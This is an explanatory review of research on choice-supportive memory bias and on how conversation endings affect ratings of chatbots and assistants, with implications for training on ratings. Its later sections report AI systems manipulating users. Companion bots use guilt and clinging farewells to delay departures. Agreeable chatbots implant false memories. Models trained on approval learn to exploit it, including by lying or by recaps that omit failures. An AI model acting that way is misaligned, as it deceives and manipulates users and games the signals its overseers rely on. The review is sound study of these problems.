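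### Who was easy to get along with?

Mather and colleagues asked students to choose between two people described in short lists. In one version, the two were possible roommates, each with five good features and five bad ones. One, from England, was good at resolving conflicts but often passed out from drinking at parties. The other, from California, had many interests but left dirty laundry around the room. After 5 or 45 minutes of unrelated questionnaires, the students saw all twenty features mixed with six new ones, such as "easy to get along with", and said whether each had belonged to the first roommate, the second or neither.

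Most of their answers were right. Across five such tests, students credited 74% to 87% of the good features they recognised to the correct option, and 84% to 95% of the bad ones. To find out whether the remaining errors favoured the chosen option, Mather and colleagues calculated how far each student's answers leaned toward option A:

$$\text{lean toward A} = (P_A + N_B) - (N_A + P_B)$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the shares of good features the student credited to A and B, and $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the shares of bad ones. They then calculated how many standard deviations each student's lean was from the average and reversed the sign for students who had chosen B. If everyone remembers the English roommate fondly, whichever roommate they chose, the average score is zero. A positive average means that people's memories favour the roommate they chose.

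| Choice (number of students) | All answers | Features credited correctly | Features credited to the wrong option | New features credited to either option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates (142) | .22 | .18 | .19 | .17 |
| Blind dates (75) | .22 | .35 | .26 | −.05 |
| Roommates, 45-minute delay (77) | .35 | .28 | .35 | .21 |
| Roommates, 5-minute delay (172) | .44 | .39 | .33 | .38 |
| Roommates, asked to reject one (207) | .28 | .28 | .18 | .21 |

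All these scores are reliably above zero except those for new features in the blind-date test and the first roommate test. The highest score, .44, comes from a test in which the students split almost evenly between the roommates. With that split, it means that the two groups of choosers differed by nearly 0.9 standard deviations in how much their memories favoured one roommate over the other.

Good features produced most of the bias in that test, where the score was .48 for good features and .20 for bad ones. Students also remembered the bad features more accurately, which left less room for error.

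The new features show that some of the bias arises after the choice. A student can't have paid special attention to "easy to get along with" while choosing, because neither description included it. Mather and colleagues think that people who can't remember where a feature came from guess based on which roommate they chose. They presumably chose the nicer one, so a nice feature probably belonged to that person. This is a sensible guess, but it consistently makes the decision look better.

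These results alone don't show that choosing distorts memory. A student's fondness for English people might lead them both to choose the English roommate and to credit that roommate with pleasant new features. Ruling this out requires experiments in which the researcher determines which option the student got or believes they chose.

### Options assigned, recommended and misreported

*Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini and colleagues, 2017) describes a follow-up by the same three researchers. Ninety-four students read about pairs of houses, roommates and cars. Half chose from each pair, and the experimenters told the other half which option they had been given. The choosers' memories favoured the options they had picked, but the other students' memories didn't favour the options they were given and, if anything, leaned slightly toward the ones they hadn't received. So being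 given an option is not enough to make people remember it favourably.

*The role of free choice in memory for past decisions* (Benney and Henkel, 2006) compared three groups. One group chose freely, one believed their option had been picked at random, and one believed it had been picked in their best interest, based on a personality profile. People in the free-choice and best-interest groups remembered their option more favourably than the alternative, but those in the random group did not. The bias seems to depend on whether people have a reason to expect that their option was the better one.

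The most direct test involved lying to people about their own decisions. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, first had 80 students choose from five pairs of options and return two days later. Fifty of them misremembered at least one choice, and in those cases their memories favoured the option they wrongly thought they had chosen. But the memories could also have led to the mistake about the choice. A student who had chosen between a black car and a red one, for example, might have vividly remembered the black car's rust and concluded that they had picked the red one.

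In a second experiment, students came back after a week and found one option in each pair already circled. The experimenter told them it was the one they had chosen, which was true for two of the pairs that counted and false for the other two. Only four of the 61 students said they thought they had chosen differently. Henkel and Mather analysed the 48 who raised no doubts and could give reasons for every choice they had supposedly made. The bias score was .47 after true reminders and .50 after false ones. Since the experimenter decided which reminders were false, an earlier preference can't explain why the students' memories favoured the circled option.

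Students also found features that fitted their supposed choice more vivid than features that didn't, even when neither option had included them. A person who misremembers in this way may therefore be quite sure of the memory. The same process also has a benefit, since students matched features to options more accurately when the reminder was true.

These experiments suggest that people infer the past from what they believe they chose. Wishful thinking may contribute too. In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, some people freely decided how generous to be, and others were forced to make the same decisions. Only those who had chosen freely and fallen short of their own standards later remembered being more generous than they had been. A need to think well of oneself explains this better than a belief that one usually chooses well, because people who had met their standards could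 hold that belief too, yet they showed no such bias.

### Four kinds of misremembering

People can misremember a choice without confusing the two options. Lind and colleagues distinguish four kinds of error and illustrate them with a choice between two houses.

| Error | What the buyer remembers | Evidence that choices cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | The chosen house had the wonderful view, which really belonged to the other | Strong, but nearly all from recognition tests |
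| Fact distortion | The chosen house was 500 metres from work, when it was a kilometre away | Found in both groups of experiments that looked for it |
| False memory | The chosen house was well insulated, though nobody mentioned insulation | Indirect |
| Selective forgetting | The chosen house was close to work, but its leaking roof has slipped their mind | Weak and inconsistent |

Every study in their review that looked for misattribution favouring the chosen option found it. Far fewer studies have examined fact distortion, and the two groups researching it disagree about the cause. One found that people already exaggerate the merits of the leading option while they are still reading about it. The other let people see all the facts when they decided, and so argues that the distortion came later. In five of their six experiments, most of the distortion came from making the favoured option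 look better rather than making its rival look worse.

The evidence for false memory comes from tests in which people mistake new features on a list for ones they have seen. They may only be guessing, and none of the studies checked whether people come up with such features unprompted. For selective forgetting, Mather and colleagues found that students recognised more good features of their chosen option in some tests but not in others. Depping and Freund, whose work Lind and colleagues also review, asked people to choose between travel packages or hospitals and then recall the features without a list. Participants' memories did not favour the option they had chosen.

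That null result matters for ratings because a rating box usually lists no features, so people have to recall them, as in Depping and Freund's experiments. In recognition tests, people are shown a feature and have to say where it belongs, which encourages guessing. The bias is therefore best established in a task that differs from giving a rating. The longest delay in the reviewed studies was also only two days, although Henkel and Mather found the bias after a week in the experiment with false reminders, which the review left out.

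Some people may be more susceptible to this bias. One study found more of it in older adults, but four others did not. In the study that found a difference, older adults who did better on tests of planning and control showed less bias. Younger adults in that study showed more bias when asked to think about how they had felt about the options, even though they remembered the features just as well.

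### Whether choosing changes liking

A person might remember every feature of an option correctly and still like it more for having chosen it. Psychologists have studied this since 1956 using Brehm's free-choice paradigm, in which people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. The standard explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having turned down something attractive, which people relieve by deciding that it wasn't so attractive.

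In 2010, Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that this pattern would appear even if nobody's liking changed. One of their examples involves three fruits that someone seems to like equally. If the person picks an apple over a banana, three orders of preference remain possible:

- apple, banana, cherry
- apple, cherry, banana
- cherry, apple, banana

The banana beats the cherry in only one of the three rankings, so a researcher who next offers a choice between the two should expect people to take the banana a third of the time, not half. In earlier experiments with children and monkeys, researchers had treated any figure below half as evidence that rejecting something makes it less appealing.

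Ratings create the same problem because they are noisy. A person may give two art prints equal ratings despite slightly preferring one. They will tend to choose the print they prefer and to rate it higher the second time. Because the same preference affects both the choice and the second rating, the choice predicts the change in ratings without causing it.

Chen and Risen tested this by changing when students made a choice. Eighty students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the two they had first ranked seventh and ninth. When students chose before the second ranking, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places on average. When they chose after it, the prints had already moved apart by 1.75 places, so the choice can't have caused that change.

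In this first study, each student made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the chosen prints, so each choice may have mattered little. In the second study, 100 students were promised the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places when students chose before the second ranking and by 0.94 when they chose after it. The extra place fits a real effect of choosing, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

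Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the artefact must always occur. Alós-Ferrer and Shi show in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the theorem is wrong as stated, though they recover part of it. This weakens Chen and Risen's claim, but it doesn't affect the evidence from students whose rankings shifted before they had chosen.

Later researchers looked for designs in which people's choices would not reflect their existing preferences. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, describe one by Sharot and colleagues, who told people they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but showed them only meaningless strings of letters. People came to like the destinations they thought they had picked, but not those a computer picked for them. Johansson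 and colleagues (2013) showed people pairs of faces and misled them about which face they had found more attractive. When the same pairs came up again, people were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected and rated it as more attractive, although their existing preferences would have favored the other face.

These studies indicate that choosing something does change how much people like it, but by less than psychologists once thought. An earlier review of ordinary free-choice experiments put the effect at 0.61 standard deviations. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that dealt with the artefact and got 0.26. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) later combined 43 such studies, covering 2,191 people, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* and got 0.40. They found no sign that leaving failed studies unpublished had inflated the figure.

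### Rating advice one has followed

Nobody in these experiments took advice from an AI system, so applying the results to ratings of such advice is an inference. Suppose an assistant compares two televisions for a shopper and recommends one. The shopper buys it, and a month later the company asks the shopper to rate the advice.

Benney and Henkel's best-interest group is the closest match. The shopper may have left the decision almost entirely to the assistant, but if they believe it picked the television to suit them, they have the same reason as that group to expect that theirs was the better one. They may then remember it as having the better sound when the other television did. If they judge the advice by the television as they remember it, they will rate the advice higher. An assistant should get no such benefit if it openly picked at random between two equally good televisions, and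 probably none if an employer imposed its pick on the user.

The bias should be strongest when the shopper has little other information. Mather and colleagues expect misattribution to be most common when people can't easily recall where a feature came from, and less common for important decisions that they remember in detail. An owner can learn from a month of watching a television whether its sound is good, but not whether the other set was cheaper or had a longer guarantee. They need to know this to judge whether the assistant recommended the right one. They may therefore rate the television fairly but the advice too highly.

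Working with an AI system may add to the confusion. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people who had used a chatbot for creative work were worse at remembering whether ideas and texts came from them or the chatbot. The shopper may similarly forget who pointed out the low energy use. But this could lower the rating if the shopper remembers the assistant's best points as their own.

A rating request that begins "You chose this television on our recommendation" resembles the reminder that Henkel and Mather gave their students, so it would probably strengthen the bias in a shopper who had partly forgotten the decision. If the company's records were wrong, the message might lead someone to praise advice they never took. Judging by the study of younger adults, asking shoppers how they felt about the two televisions before asking for the rating might also strengthen the bias.

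*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers controlled who received advice from an AI system. From before the task to after it, confidence in the AI rose more among people who received advice than among those who didn't. This fits the idea that following advice makes it look better, but the advice may simply have been good, and the experiment did not test what people remembered about the options.

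### Advice taken and advice refused

A developer might compare ratings from users who followed an assistant's advice with ratings from users who ignored it, to see which group is better off. A gap between the two could reflect any mix of three causes. The advice may have been better in the cases where people took it. The people who took it may have been those it suited, as Chen and Risen's students chose the prints they already preferred. And taking or refusing the advice may have changed how people remember it. Only the first cause concerns the quality of the advice, and the ratings alone can't separate it from the other two.

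Advice that people refuse is especially hard to rate, because they never find out how it would have turned out. *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options* reports that people assume the option they rejected would have had the opposite outcome to the one they chose. A shopper who ignored the assistant and is happy with a different television may therefore conclude that the advice was poor, even if the recommended set was better still. If the television they chose breaks down, the same advice starts to look wise. Their rating then depends on how their own choice turned out, whether or not the assistant was right about it.

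The problem also affects comparisons between two assistants. Suppose that advice of true quality $q$ gains $b$ stars when people follow it and loses $b$ when they don't. If a share $p$ of users follow it, the average rating is

$$q + bp - b(1-p) = q + b(2p - 1)$$

Suppose $q$ is 3.5 stars and $b$ is 0.2, so users who follow the advice rate it 3.7 and users who refuse it rate it 3.3. An assistant whose advice half of users follow then averages 3.5, while an equally good assistant whose advice 80% follow averages 3.62. The real gain and loss may be unequal, and disappointment could reverse either, but the more persuasive assistant scores higher as long as users rate advice higher when they follow it than when they refuse it.

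Training on these ratings would reward persuasion as well as quality. An assistant could get more people to follow its advice by sounding more certain or by recommending what the user already seemed to want. Either would raise the average rating without anyone getting a better television. This calculation assumes that everyone gives a rating. If people who ignored the advice did not fill in the questionnaire, the company would have ratings mainly from people who followed the advice and so had a reason to remember it favorably.

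Choosing might also affect the paid raters who compare two answers for a reward model. If a rater picks the better answer first and scores both afterward, picking could widen the gap between the scores. The formula for training a reward model uses only which answer won, so the wider gap would not affect it. But a developer who also trains on the size of the preference would be training on an exaggerated one. Scoring both answers before choosing would avoid this.

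Replacing the raters with AI models would not necessarily help. Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found that agents built on large language models also favoured options they had chosen. The bias varied greatly with the prompt's wording and with how much earlier context the agent kept. It grew when the agents "perceive they are in control", and it may be weaker in larger models. Some agents still did better than a group of 284 well-educated people on similar evaluation tasks. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) divides the agents' errors into two kinds: making up details that favour the chosen option, and judging its neutral features too favourably. Developers can check a transcript for invented details, but that check would miss a model that gets every feature right and still scores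 its own choice too high.

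## Conversations with machines: what final ratings reflect

People seem to rate chatbot conversations higher when they end pleasantly, but the evidence is weaker than it is from cold-water experiments. The most direct figure comes from a 2018 competition and compares groups of users who were not randomly assigned. Studies that compare ratings of single replies with a rating of the whole conversation disagree about which replies count most. There are better experiments on the related questions of how chatbots keep people talking after they have said goodbye and how chatbots change what people remember.

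### Tartan's goodbye

In Amazon's Alexa Prize, teams built chatbots that people could talk to through Alexa speakers and then rate from 1 to 5. Tartan was a 2018 entry from Carnegie Mellon University. Larionov, Kaden and colleagues (2018) report in *Tartan* that conversations ending with the bot's goodbye script got ratings 11% higher than conversations that Amazon's software cut off.

The two kinds of ending arose from a competition rule. Whenever Amazon's software classified a remark as a wish to leave, the bot had to stop without another word. But the software missed many such remarks, and users often had trouble ending the conversation. The team therefore added its own script for the remarks the software missed. Tartan would say that the user seemed not to want to talk anymore, ask whether they would like to stop, and exchange a few pleasantries before ending the conversation.

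Larionov and colleagues concluded that the script caused the higher ratings, because the two groups of conversations were "otherwise indistinguishable". They give no figures to support this, and the groups differed at least in what their users had said. The team had noticed that Amazon's software was good at recognising plain commands such as "stop". The software could more easily miss a user who said that it was nice to chat but dinner was ready. That user would probably be more likely to give a good rating, whatever the bot said next, than one who said "stop", who may well have been bored or annoyed.

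The team's other results show how much the user's state of mind could matter. Tartan opened by asking people how they were, and those in a great mood gave ratings 1.4 points higher than those who were unhappy. If the average rating was about 3, the goodbye's 11% is a third of a point. To produce that from opening mood alone, the group that got cut off would have needed about 24 percentage points more unhappy users in place of cheerful ones:

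$$\frac{0.33}{1.4} \approx 0.24$$

That is a lot, since users reported a great mood about seven times as often as an unhappy one. But mood at the start is only part of what ratings reflect, since a user who started out cheerful could be fed up by the end. The team also scored how positive users' remarks were, from −1 to 1, and each extra point went with a rating 0.33 higher.

Even if the script did raise the ratings, it may not have done so because it came last. Tartan mixed scripted replies with ones that it retrieved or generated, and the larger the scripted share of a conversation, the better people tended to rate it. A scripted goodbye adds some better-than-average turns, which would raise a plain average too. It also asks people what they want, and they may like being asked. (The script made it easier to leave as well, which is a real improvement, but this can't explain the gap because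 the other group got away immediately.)

The rules prevented the team from adding a goodbye to conversations that Amazon's software had ended. But the team could have dropped the pleasantries from a random half of the scripted endings. That would have fairly tested Larionov and colleagues' idea that a positive ending makes the whole conversation seem better. The idea is plausible, given the general evidence on endings in short, unbroken experiences, but the 11% is not a good estimate of how much a goodbye raises ratings.

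### Which replies count

Researchers can study endings without changing them if people rate each reply as well as the whole conversation. They then look for the weights that best predict the final rating:

$$\text{final rating} \approx \sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t \, r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the rating of the bot's reply in turn $t$, and $w_t$ is how much that turn counts. Equal weights would mean that people average the turn ratings. If the weights rise toward the end, later turns count more.

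In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) paid people to chat with one of four related chatbots until each side had spoken six times. After each reply, the person marked whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end they scored the bot from 1 to 5 on similar questions. Ratings of later replies predicted the final scores better than ratings of earlier ones. Smith and colleagues interpret this as a possible recency bias, meaning that people remember the latest turns best.

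The early turns of these conversations may have given people less to judge. Every person's first message was "Hi!", so the bot's first reply was usually a greeting. If people decide more or less at random whether to mark a greeting as engaging, those marks can't predict anything, and the first turn will get a low weight even from someone with a perfect memory. Some faults also take time to appear, such as a bot contradicting something it said earlier, so a rater may learn more about the bot from a late turn than from an early one.

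*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro and colleagues, 2022) examined conversations with a clearer purpose. It used 40 written conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and outside raters judged the recommender as if it were a computer system. Five raters read each conversation and scored three selected replies, then rated the whole conversation on a new page, without being able to go back. A suggestion that the film seeker accepted in the last turn had more weight in the overall score than earlier turns did. In 10.8% of the comments explaining their scores, raters mentioned success at the end, such as the system "finally" recommending a good movie.

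The last suggestion arguably deserves extra weight, because it is often the one that solves the problem. The raters were also forgiving of slow conversations. They judged just over half of the conversations inefficient, meaning that no suitable suggestion came within the first three exchanges, but gave 64% of these a satisfactory overall score. This looks a little like duration neglect, though efficiency still correlated .57 with the overall score, compared with .83 for task completion.

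Early turns mattered more in a study of conversational search, in which people look something up by asking an assistant instead of typing keywords. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) had 51 people bring their own questions to an assistant that was in fact another person using a search engine. This produced 1,131 conversations in Chinese. After each one, the user went back through it, rated every turn in order and then rated the whole conversation.

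To test different weights, Chu and colleagues took pairs of conversations by the same user, one satisfactory and one not, and tried to pick out the satisfactory one from the turn ratings alone. Giving more weight to the first turns worked slightly better than weighting every turn equally. Accuracy rose from 86.3% to 87.4% when they used the users' own ratings and took the median as the measure of a typical turn.

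| | Who talked | Who rated the turns, and when | What ended the conversation | Turns that counted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Paid workers and chatbots | The worker, after each reply | A limit of six turns each | Later ones |
| Siro and colleagues | Two people discussing films | Outsiders, reading afterward | The speakers were finished | The last, if its suggestion succeeded |
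| Chu and colleagues | A user and a person posing as a search assistant | The user, after the conversation | The user chose to stop | Earlier ones |

### What could reconcile them

The simplest explanation is that raters give weight to the turn that matters most, which comes at different points in different kinds of conversation. People who look something up usually ask their main question first, then follow up or say thanks. People looking for a film go through several suggestions before one appeals to them. In small talk with a bot, the greeting comes first and the bot's failings show later. This would explain all three results without assuming that people forget anything.

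The rating procedure may also matter. Smith and colleagues cite older psychological research in which the latest information had the most influence when people judged immediately. Their own raters also judged immediately, when the first reply was several minutes old. Chu and colleagues' users had just reread the whole conversation, which would have refreshed their memory of its beginning. The procedures differ in so many other ways that we can't tell how much of the disagreement this explains. An experiment could settle it by having a random half of users reread their conversation before rating it.

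Another difference is who decides when to stop. Chu and colleagues assume that a user goes on only if they still have patience and still lack something they want. If $p_t$ is the chance that the user still has patience after turn $t$, and $s_t$ the chance that they have already got what they need, then

$$P(\text{user continues after turn } t) = p_t (1 - s_t)$$

A conversation can end because it went well or because the user gave up. Satisfactory conversations averaged 3.15 assistant turns and unsatisfactory ones 2.62, which suggests that users often left after a poor early answer. In conversations this short, the first turn is close to the last, so a bad first answer followed by "never mind" could count as evidence that early turns affect the rating or that endings do, depending on how the turns are divided.

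Outside raters are also an imperfect substitute for users. Chu and colleagues had groups of three outsiders rate some of the same conversations. Each group's median rating exactly matched the user's own overall rating in only a third of cases, or 62% if "satisfied" and "highly satisfied" count as the same. Siro and colleagues' finding about last suggestions may therefore reflect how outsiders judge a conversation that ends well more than how the film seeker felt.

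People can miss a chatbot's flaws when they judge a conversation as a whole. Smith and colleagues compared a chatbot trained for conversation with a version trained only on Reddit posts, whose replies made less sense in context. When people chatted and picked the more human of two possible replies at each turn, they chose the conversation-trained bot's reply 84% of the time, excluding the first turn. When people read two complete conversations and picked the more human speaker, they chose that bot only 54% of the time. Asked which they preferred, the chatters chose it 82% of the time and the readers 70%. A nonsensical reply is hard to overlook when it answers something you have just said, but the difference is not purely an effect of looking back, because the readers were judging other people's conversations.

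### Search measures that favour recent queries

A search session often takes several queries, and researchers who compare search engines want one score for the whole session. *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (Chen, Dou and Mao, 2024) describes two opposite ways to weight the queries. An older measure, session-based discounted cumulative gain, gives later queries less weight. Recency-aware measures give them more, because user studies had found that the latest queries had a stronger effect on people's satisfaction with the session.

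Suppose a user's three queries return results worth 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, in that order. With invented weights of 3, 2 and 1, the session's weighted average score is 0.38. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, it is 0.62. Reversing the order of the results would swap the two scores.

Recency-aware measures matched users' satisfaction ratings better than the other measures their designers compared. That is a good reason to use them to predict what people will say about a session, but a weaker reason to build a search engine that maximises them. The users in those studies may have given the last query extra weight because it found what they wanted, or because it was fresh in their minds. The measure gives a higher score to sessions that end well in either case.

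Chen and colleagues have a different complaint, which applies to both approaches. These measures take the user's series of queries as given. If a better system had answered the first query properly, the second and third might never have happened, and a score that adds up three queries can't fully reward this. Their own measure treats everything the user reads in a session as one long text and compares it with an ideal session, in which all the useful pages come first:

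$$\text{score} = \frac{U_{\text{actual}}}{U_{\text{ideal}}}, \qquad U = \sum_{x} g(x)\, \max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{x}{L}\right)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the value of what the user reads at position $x$ in the text, and $L$ is the most that anyone would read in a session. If $L$ is 10,000 characters, a useful passage keeps 90% of its value when the user reaches it after 1,000 characters, and 40% after 6,000. The measure also adds a stretch of blank text for each new query, to represent the time spent rephrasing the question. Chen and colleagues report that the resulting scores still agree well with users' satisfaction. In the two spreadsheet chats, a measure of this kind would give a higher score to the curt assistant, which found the help page in half the time.

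### Modern assistants

All of these conversations took place before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and in two of the three studies of single turns, a human played the machine. We can still learn something about raters from the findings, since raters have presumably not changed much, but we can learn less about today's assistants, which are far less likely than Tartan to lose track of a conversation.

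To repeat the comparison with a modern assistant, researchers would need the same users to rate both the individual replies and the whole conversation. Older collections come close. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes one called FED, which includes 375 rated replies from conversations that also have overall ratings. Recent collections seem to have only one of the two kinds of rating.

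*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of predicting how satisfied users are with single replies. It uses 6,474 replies to 90 people who were planning meals, gifts, trips or courses of study, and who rated each reply themselves from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues argue that a few key turns can decide how satisfied a user is, and that a score for the whole conversation dilutes their effect. The worry is reasonable, but they assume it and do not test it against whole-conversation scores.

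Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a language model would struggle to fill the gap by guessing how a user would have rated each turn of a conversation that already has an overall rating. When a model judged replies without any knowledge of the user, its scores correlated only .19 with the user's own. Their best method, which drew on how the same person had rated other conversations, reached .36.

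*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) describes a study in which forty people kept a diary for up to four months by chatting with an AI companion called Luke. They gave each of 1,872 sessions an overall rating from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly varied how much of the earlier conversations the system could draw on. The ratings did not change with the amount of memory, although the system correctly answered 70% of test questions about past conversations when it had the most memory and 20% when it had only a summary.

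Single moments did seem to matter. In 48 sessions, the user mentioned something from an earlier chat or asked whether Luke remembered it. Ratings were about half a standard deviation higher when Luke's reply showed that it remembered (0.56, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.98). Users typically sent about six messages in a session, so one good reply would be a sizeable part of it. But this is a correlation in a small number of sessions, and Sumida and colleagues did not examine whether such moments counted more near the end.

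In the same study, nine of the 40 users gave nearly the same score every time, and the researchers left them out of the analysis of satisfaction. Some may have been equally happy with every session. Others had probably stopped thinking about the question, in which case their ratings reflect nothing about the conversation, including how it ended.

### Farewells that keep people talking

Tartan's goodbye let people leave, whereas some chatbots try to delay the end of the conversation. The two are easy to confuse because both depend on what the bot says when someone wants to leave. A pleasant ending might improve the rating, while a delaying reply keeps the user longer, possibly without benefiting them.

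The best evidence on delaying comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in 11.5% of conversations with Flourish, a wellness app, and 23.2% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share was over half in the longest conversations, so the people who say goodbye are often those who were most involved.

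To see how the bots respond, De Freitas and colleagues held 200 conversations with each of six apps. A language model wrote the user's side for four exchanges, and then the user said goodbye. The researchers looked for six tactics in the reply: suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something they would miss, acting hurt, pressing them with questions, ignoring the goodbye, and claiming to hold them back physically. They found at least one in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, run by a public benefit corporation, used none of the tactics.

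De Freitas and colleagues see a commercial motive, since most of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or other purchases, all of which benefit from longer use. That may be right, but the audit shows only what the bots wrote. A language model playing a jealous boyfriend might produce such lines because it was trained on a lot of romantic fiction, even if nobody at the company wanted them.

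Whatever their origin, the replies keep people chatting. In an experiment with 1,161 people, each person chatted with a bot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got one of six replies at random. They could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. The table shows how they responded. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 other people each read one of these replies and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

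| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| There is "one more thing" it wants to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| It complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

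De Freitas and colleagues asked people whether continuing the conversation had seemed fun or pleasant, and the answers did not explain the extra time they stayed. Curiosity explained it when the bot had one more thing to say, and anger explained some of the extra messages, because people wrote back to complain. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three quarters of them the user said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening.

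A further experiment with 1,160 people tested only the "one more thing" reply. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but made no reliable difference to expected enjoyment, which stayed at about 57. It worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. (People answered these questions once they had finished, so they too were looking back, though only by a few minutes.)

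Nobody in these experiments rated the whole conversation, so we don't know how the tactics would affect a final rating, but the intention to quit is a rough guide. Grabbing the user's arm or acting needy made people much more inclined to quit, so such lines would probably score badly in ratings used for training. The "one more thing" reply kept people about six times as long as a friendly goodbye did, and those who read it were no more likely to want to quit than those who read a neutral reply. But the neutral reply was a cool "Okay. That's all for now", and a warm farewell might have done better.

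The two kinds of ending come from different training signals. Training on time spent rewards a bot for delaying the end of a conversation. Training on approval can have the opposite effect, as when Meta's models learned from users' heart reactions to say goodbye too early. If a developer uses both signals, each would probably correct the cruder tactics that the other encourages. But a well-placed hook at the end could score well on both, since it adds minutes and may not lower the star rating.

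### What a chatbot can make people remember

A chatbot can also affect a rating by changing what the user thinks happened. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery, then had most of them answer 25 questions about it. Five of the questions were misleading. One was about a security camera near where the robbers had left their car, although the robbers had come on foot.

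Some people answered misleading questions on a form, and others answered them to a chatbot that only read them out. A third group talked to a chatbot built on a language model, which was told to agree with their answers and elaborate on them. If someone answered yes to the question about the camera, it praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle. A control group got no misleading questions. Everyone then took a memory test, and again a week later. The table shows the average percentage of the five false details that people accepted.

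| | Straight away | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Questions on a form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot reading out the questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The chatbot format had little effect by itself, since the difference between the form and the simple chatbot could be chance. The increase in false memories came from the chatbot's agreement and praise. People who received them were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, but no more confident in their true ones. Over the week, the gap between the agreeable chatbot and the control group shrank from about 26 points to 16, but only because the control group's memories got worse.

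*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a later study of 180 people, tested a less obvious method, in which chatbots slipped small pieces of false information into a conversation. This also increased false memories. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, people also became less confident about what they remembered correctly. The researchers used a single article with no personal importance to the participants and tested memory only right away.

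Many assistants end a long task with a recap. In the spreadsheet chat, the assistant might write, "We tracked down the error together and got your formula working." The recap is true, but it leaves out the failed fix that the assistant offered twice. A user who rates the chat a moment later does so with the assistant's own short, favourable account of the half hour in front of them.

Chan and colleagues' results do not establish that this works. Their participants watched a stranger's crime once, in silence, and could not check the video, while the spreadsheet user lived through the half hour and can scroll up. Details of who did what may be easier to change than the memory of having been annoyed. In *The AI Memory Gap*, people who came up with ideas with a chatbot and then developed them alone correctly remembered the source of only 38% of the ideas, compared with 92% for those who worked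 without AI throughout. Their confidence fell by only five or six points on a 100-point scale. If the assistant's recap credits the assistant with the user's idea, the user may well believe it.

Summaries of past conversations might affect ratings more as time passes. Sumida and colleagues' diary writers could read such summaries before each new conversation. Someone asked to rate a whole month with Luke would probably have relied on them, because they are much quicker to read than the conversations. Everyone had the same access to the summaries, so the study can't show whether they changed anyone's opinion.

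A developer could find out by giving users one of three endings at random: no recap, a flattering one, or one that mentions how long the task took and what went wrong. The last could make ratings more accurate, because people tend to take duration into account once something draws their attention to it. But if users gave lower ratings after reading that the first two fixes had failed, training on those ratings would teach the assistant to leave out the failures.

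## A holiday planner trained on star ratings

In 2022, Early and colleagues suggested that an AI system could plan holidays, learn from customers' star ratings, and work out how much those ratings depend on the best moment and the ending. It could then spend the travel budget where it would earn the most stars. Simple arithmetic shows that such a planner could get excellent ratings for holidays that were mostly poor. Nobody seems to have shown a real system doing this, but models trained on other kinds of user approval have learned to exploit that approval, sometimes by lying.

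### Dividing one rating among many days

Early and colleagues imagine the planner as one of several uses for their method, but they did not build it. A customer gives one rating for a whole trip, while the planner has to decide what to arrange for each day. It therefore needs that rating divided into a separate reward for each step.

Developers also apply the usual approach, a plain sum of step rewards, to real ratings. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) divides the single score a person gives after a conversation into rewards for each turn. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses a language model to infer from the conversation how much each turn contributed to the score. In one version, the model also receives written descriptions of pitch, gaze and facial expression.

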